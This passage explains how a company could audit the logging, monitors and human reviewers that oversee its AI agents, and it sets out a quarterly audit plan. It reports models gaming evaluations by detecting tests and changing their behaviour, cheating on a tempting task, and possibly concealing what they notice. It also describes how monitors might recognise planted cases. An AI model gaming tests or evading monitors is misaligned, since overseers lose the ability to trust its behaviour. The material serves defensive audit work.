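The engineers who built a monitor tend to write seeds they designed it to catch, so someone else should write the seeds, choose the measures and keep the sealed half. In a small company, this could be an engineer from another team who reports to a different manager. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes logging, monitoring, incident response, escalation and override controls among the areas internal auditors could cover.

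Internal auditors know the systems, but they work for the company they are judging. An outsider should therefore repeat part of the audit, perhaps once a year. Brundage and colleagues say that, to be independent, outside auditors should disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. The company, they say, should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

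By those standards, the 2026 exercises were useful but incomplete. Apollo Research sells a competing product, which its *Announcing Watcher Live* describes as a real-time monitor that works with Claude Code, and Apollo says it will use lessons from its audits in its own monitoring. That could give it a motive to find faults in a competitor's system, though hopes of further work could have the opposite effect. The miss rates also come from Anthropic's article, not Apollo's. Apollo did re-test the repairs, however. In the METR and Redwood exercise, the auditors had much deeper access and METR published its own summary. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but according to Cross the auditors haven't verified this.

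### Why audits may get harder

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. It describes more than twenty ways in which current oversight methods could degrade. For example, models might stop reasoning in readable text, store memories in a form that people can't read, or continue learning after release, so that the model in use is no longer the one that auditors tested.

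One of these threats, evaluation gaming, directly affects audits. A model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, so the results no longer show how it behaves in ordinary use. The experts disagreed about how much weight to give "honeypots", controlled scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that they depend on properties developers don't routinely measure, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed. Taylor, giving a personal view, calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible". The report's ratings of likelihood and severity are judgements, not measurements, and the interviewees don't necessarily endorse its recommendations.

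Later measurements support the warning about tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded from Mythos's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have also gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

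Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work on one task.

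By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose had opposite effects. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's line mentioned what the benchmark measured and so hinted at its purpose. A test can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is, so an auditor can't assume that any error understates the agent's safety.

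Much of the shop's audit avoids this problem because it tests the oversight and not the agent. Whether a scripted event reaches the log doesn't depend on what any model believes. But the monitor is usually a model too, and it might recognise a planted case. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) offer an open tool for measuring how easily models recognise tests. They found that the rankings can change depending on which model produced the ordinary transcripts used for comparison, so the shop should compare its planted cases with runs by its own agent. In a simple check, the auditors mix 50 planted runs with 50 ordinary ones and ask the monitor's model which are tests. About 50 correct answers would be no better than guessing, while 80 would mean that the planted cases need rewriting. This check may work less well over time, since Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable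 models to be better at concealing what they have noticed.

*Loss of Oversight* also recommends keeping some sources of evidence out of training, as an independent check. For the shop, this means having one monitor that engineers never adjust in response to an audit and that is likely to fail for different reasons from the others. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases independently, only 1% of cases will get past both, but if they share a blind spot, up to 10% could.

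Auditors should also limit their claims to what they tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit method that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, auditors could report that the monitor flagged 70 of 80 deletions they wrote in October, but that result doesn't show that it catches 88% of harmful deletions in general.

### A quarterly plan for the shop

| When | Work | Who |
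|---|---|---|
| Every day | One seeded event goes through the logging system | Automatic |
| Every working day | One seeded request appears among the real ones, about 60 a quarter | Auditor |
| Week 1 | List what has changed, set the pass marks, write 160 harmful and 160 harmless runs, and seal half of each | Auditor |
| Week 2 | Run 60 scripted events through the record, and test both sides of every limit in the boundary | Auditor |
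| Week 3 | Score the monitors on the open half | Auditor |
| Weeks 4–8 | Repair the faults | Engineers |
| Week 9 | Run the old and new monitors on the sealed half | Auditor |
| Week 10 | Report to the person who can suspend the agents | Auditor |

At three minutes each, 60 seeded requests a quarter take reviewers only three hours in total. The requests should cover several kinds of harm and reach every reviewer, at different times of day.

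Suppose the first quarter goes as follows. The record holds 57 of the 60 scripted events in full, and the 3 missing ones all come from one overnight script. On the sealed half, the old monitor misses 24 of 80 harmful runs and the repaired one misses 10, with no increase in false alarms. Reviewers refuse 40 of the 60 harmful requests. For harm that only a monitor's alarm would bring to a person, the chance of stopping it is roughly:

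recorded × flagged × refused = 0.95 × 0.875 × 0.667 ≈ 55%

Before the repair, the overall catch rate was about 44%. A perfect monitor would now raise it only to 63%, whereas perfect reviewers would raise it to 83%. The next quarter's effort should therefore go into improving the case file and reducing the reviewers' workload, even though engineers may find the monitor more interesting to work on.

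The multiplication assumes that the three parts fail independently, but a subtle case may well escape both the monitor and the reviewer. The auditor should therefore also send about 20 seeds through the whole chain on the copied database. The reviewers' 67% is uncertain too, with a plausible range of 54% to 77%, but it is a much better value of r for the threshold calculation than a guess. With a $5 review and a $10,000 loss, it raises the threshold to 0.075%, from 0.05% for a perfect reviewer.

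Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The shop's report should therefore list the versions of the model, monitor, tools and permissions that the auditor tested. If the shop changes the model in week 11, the monitor's score expires that day, but the result of the fingerprint check's test remains valid.
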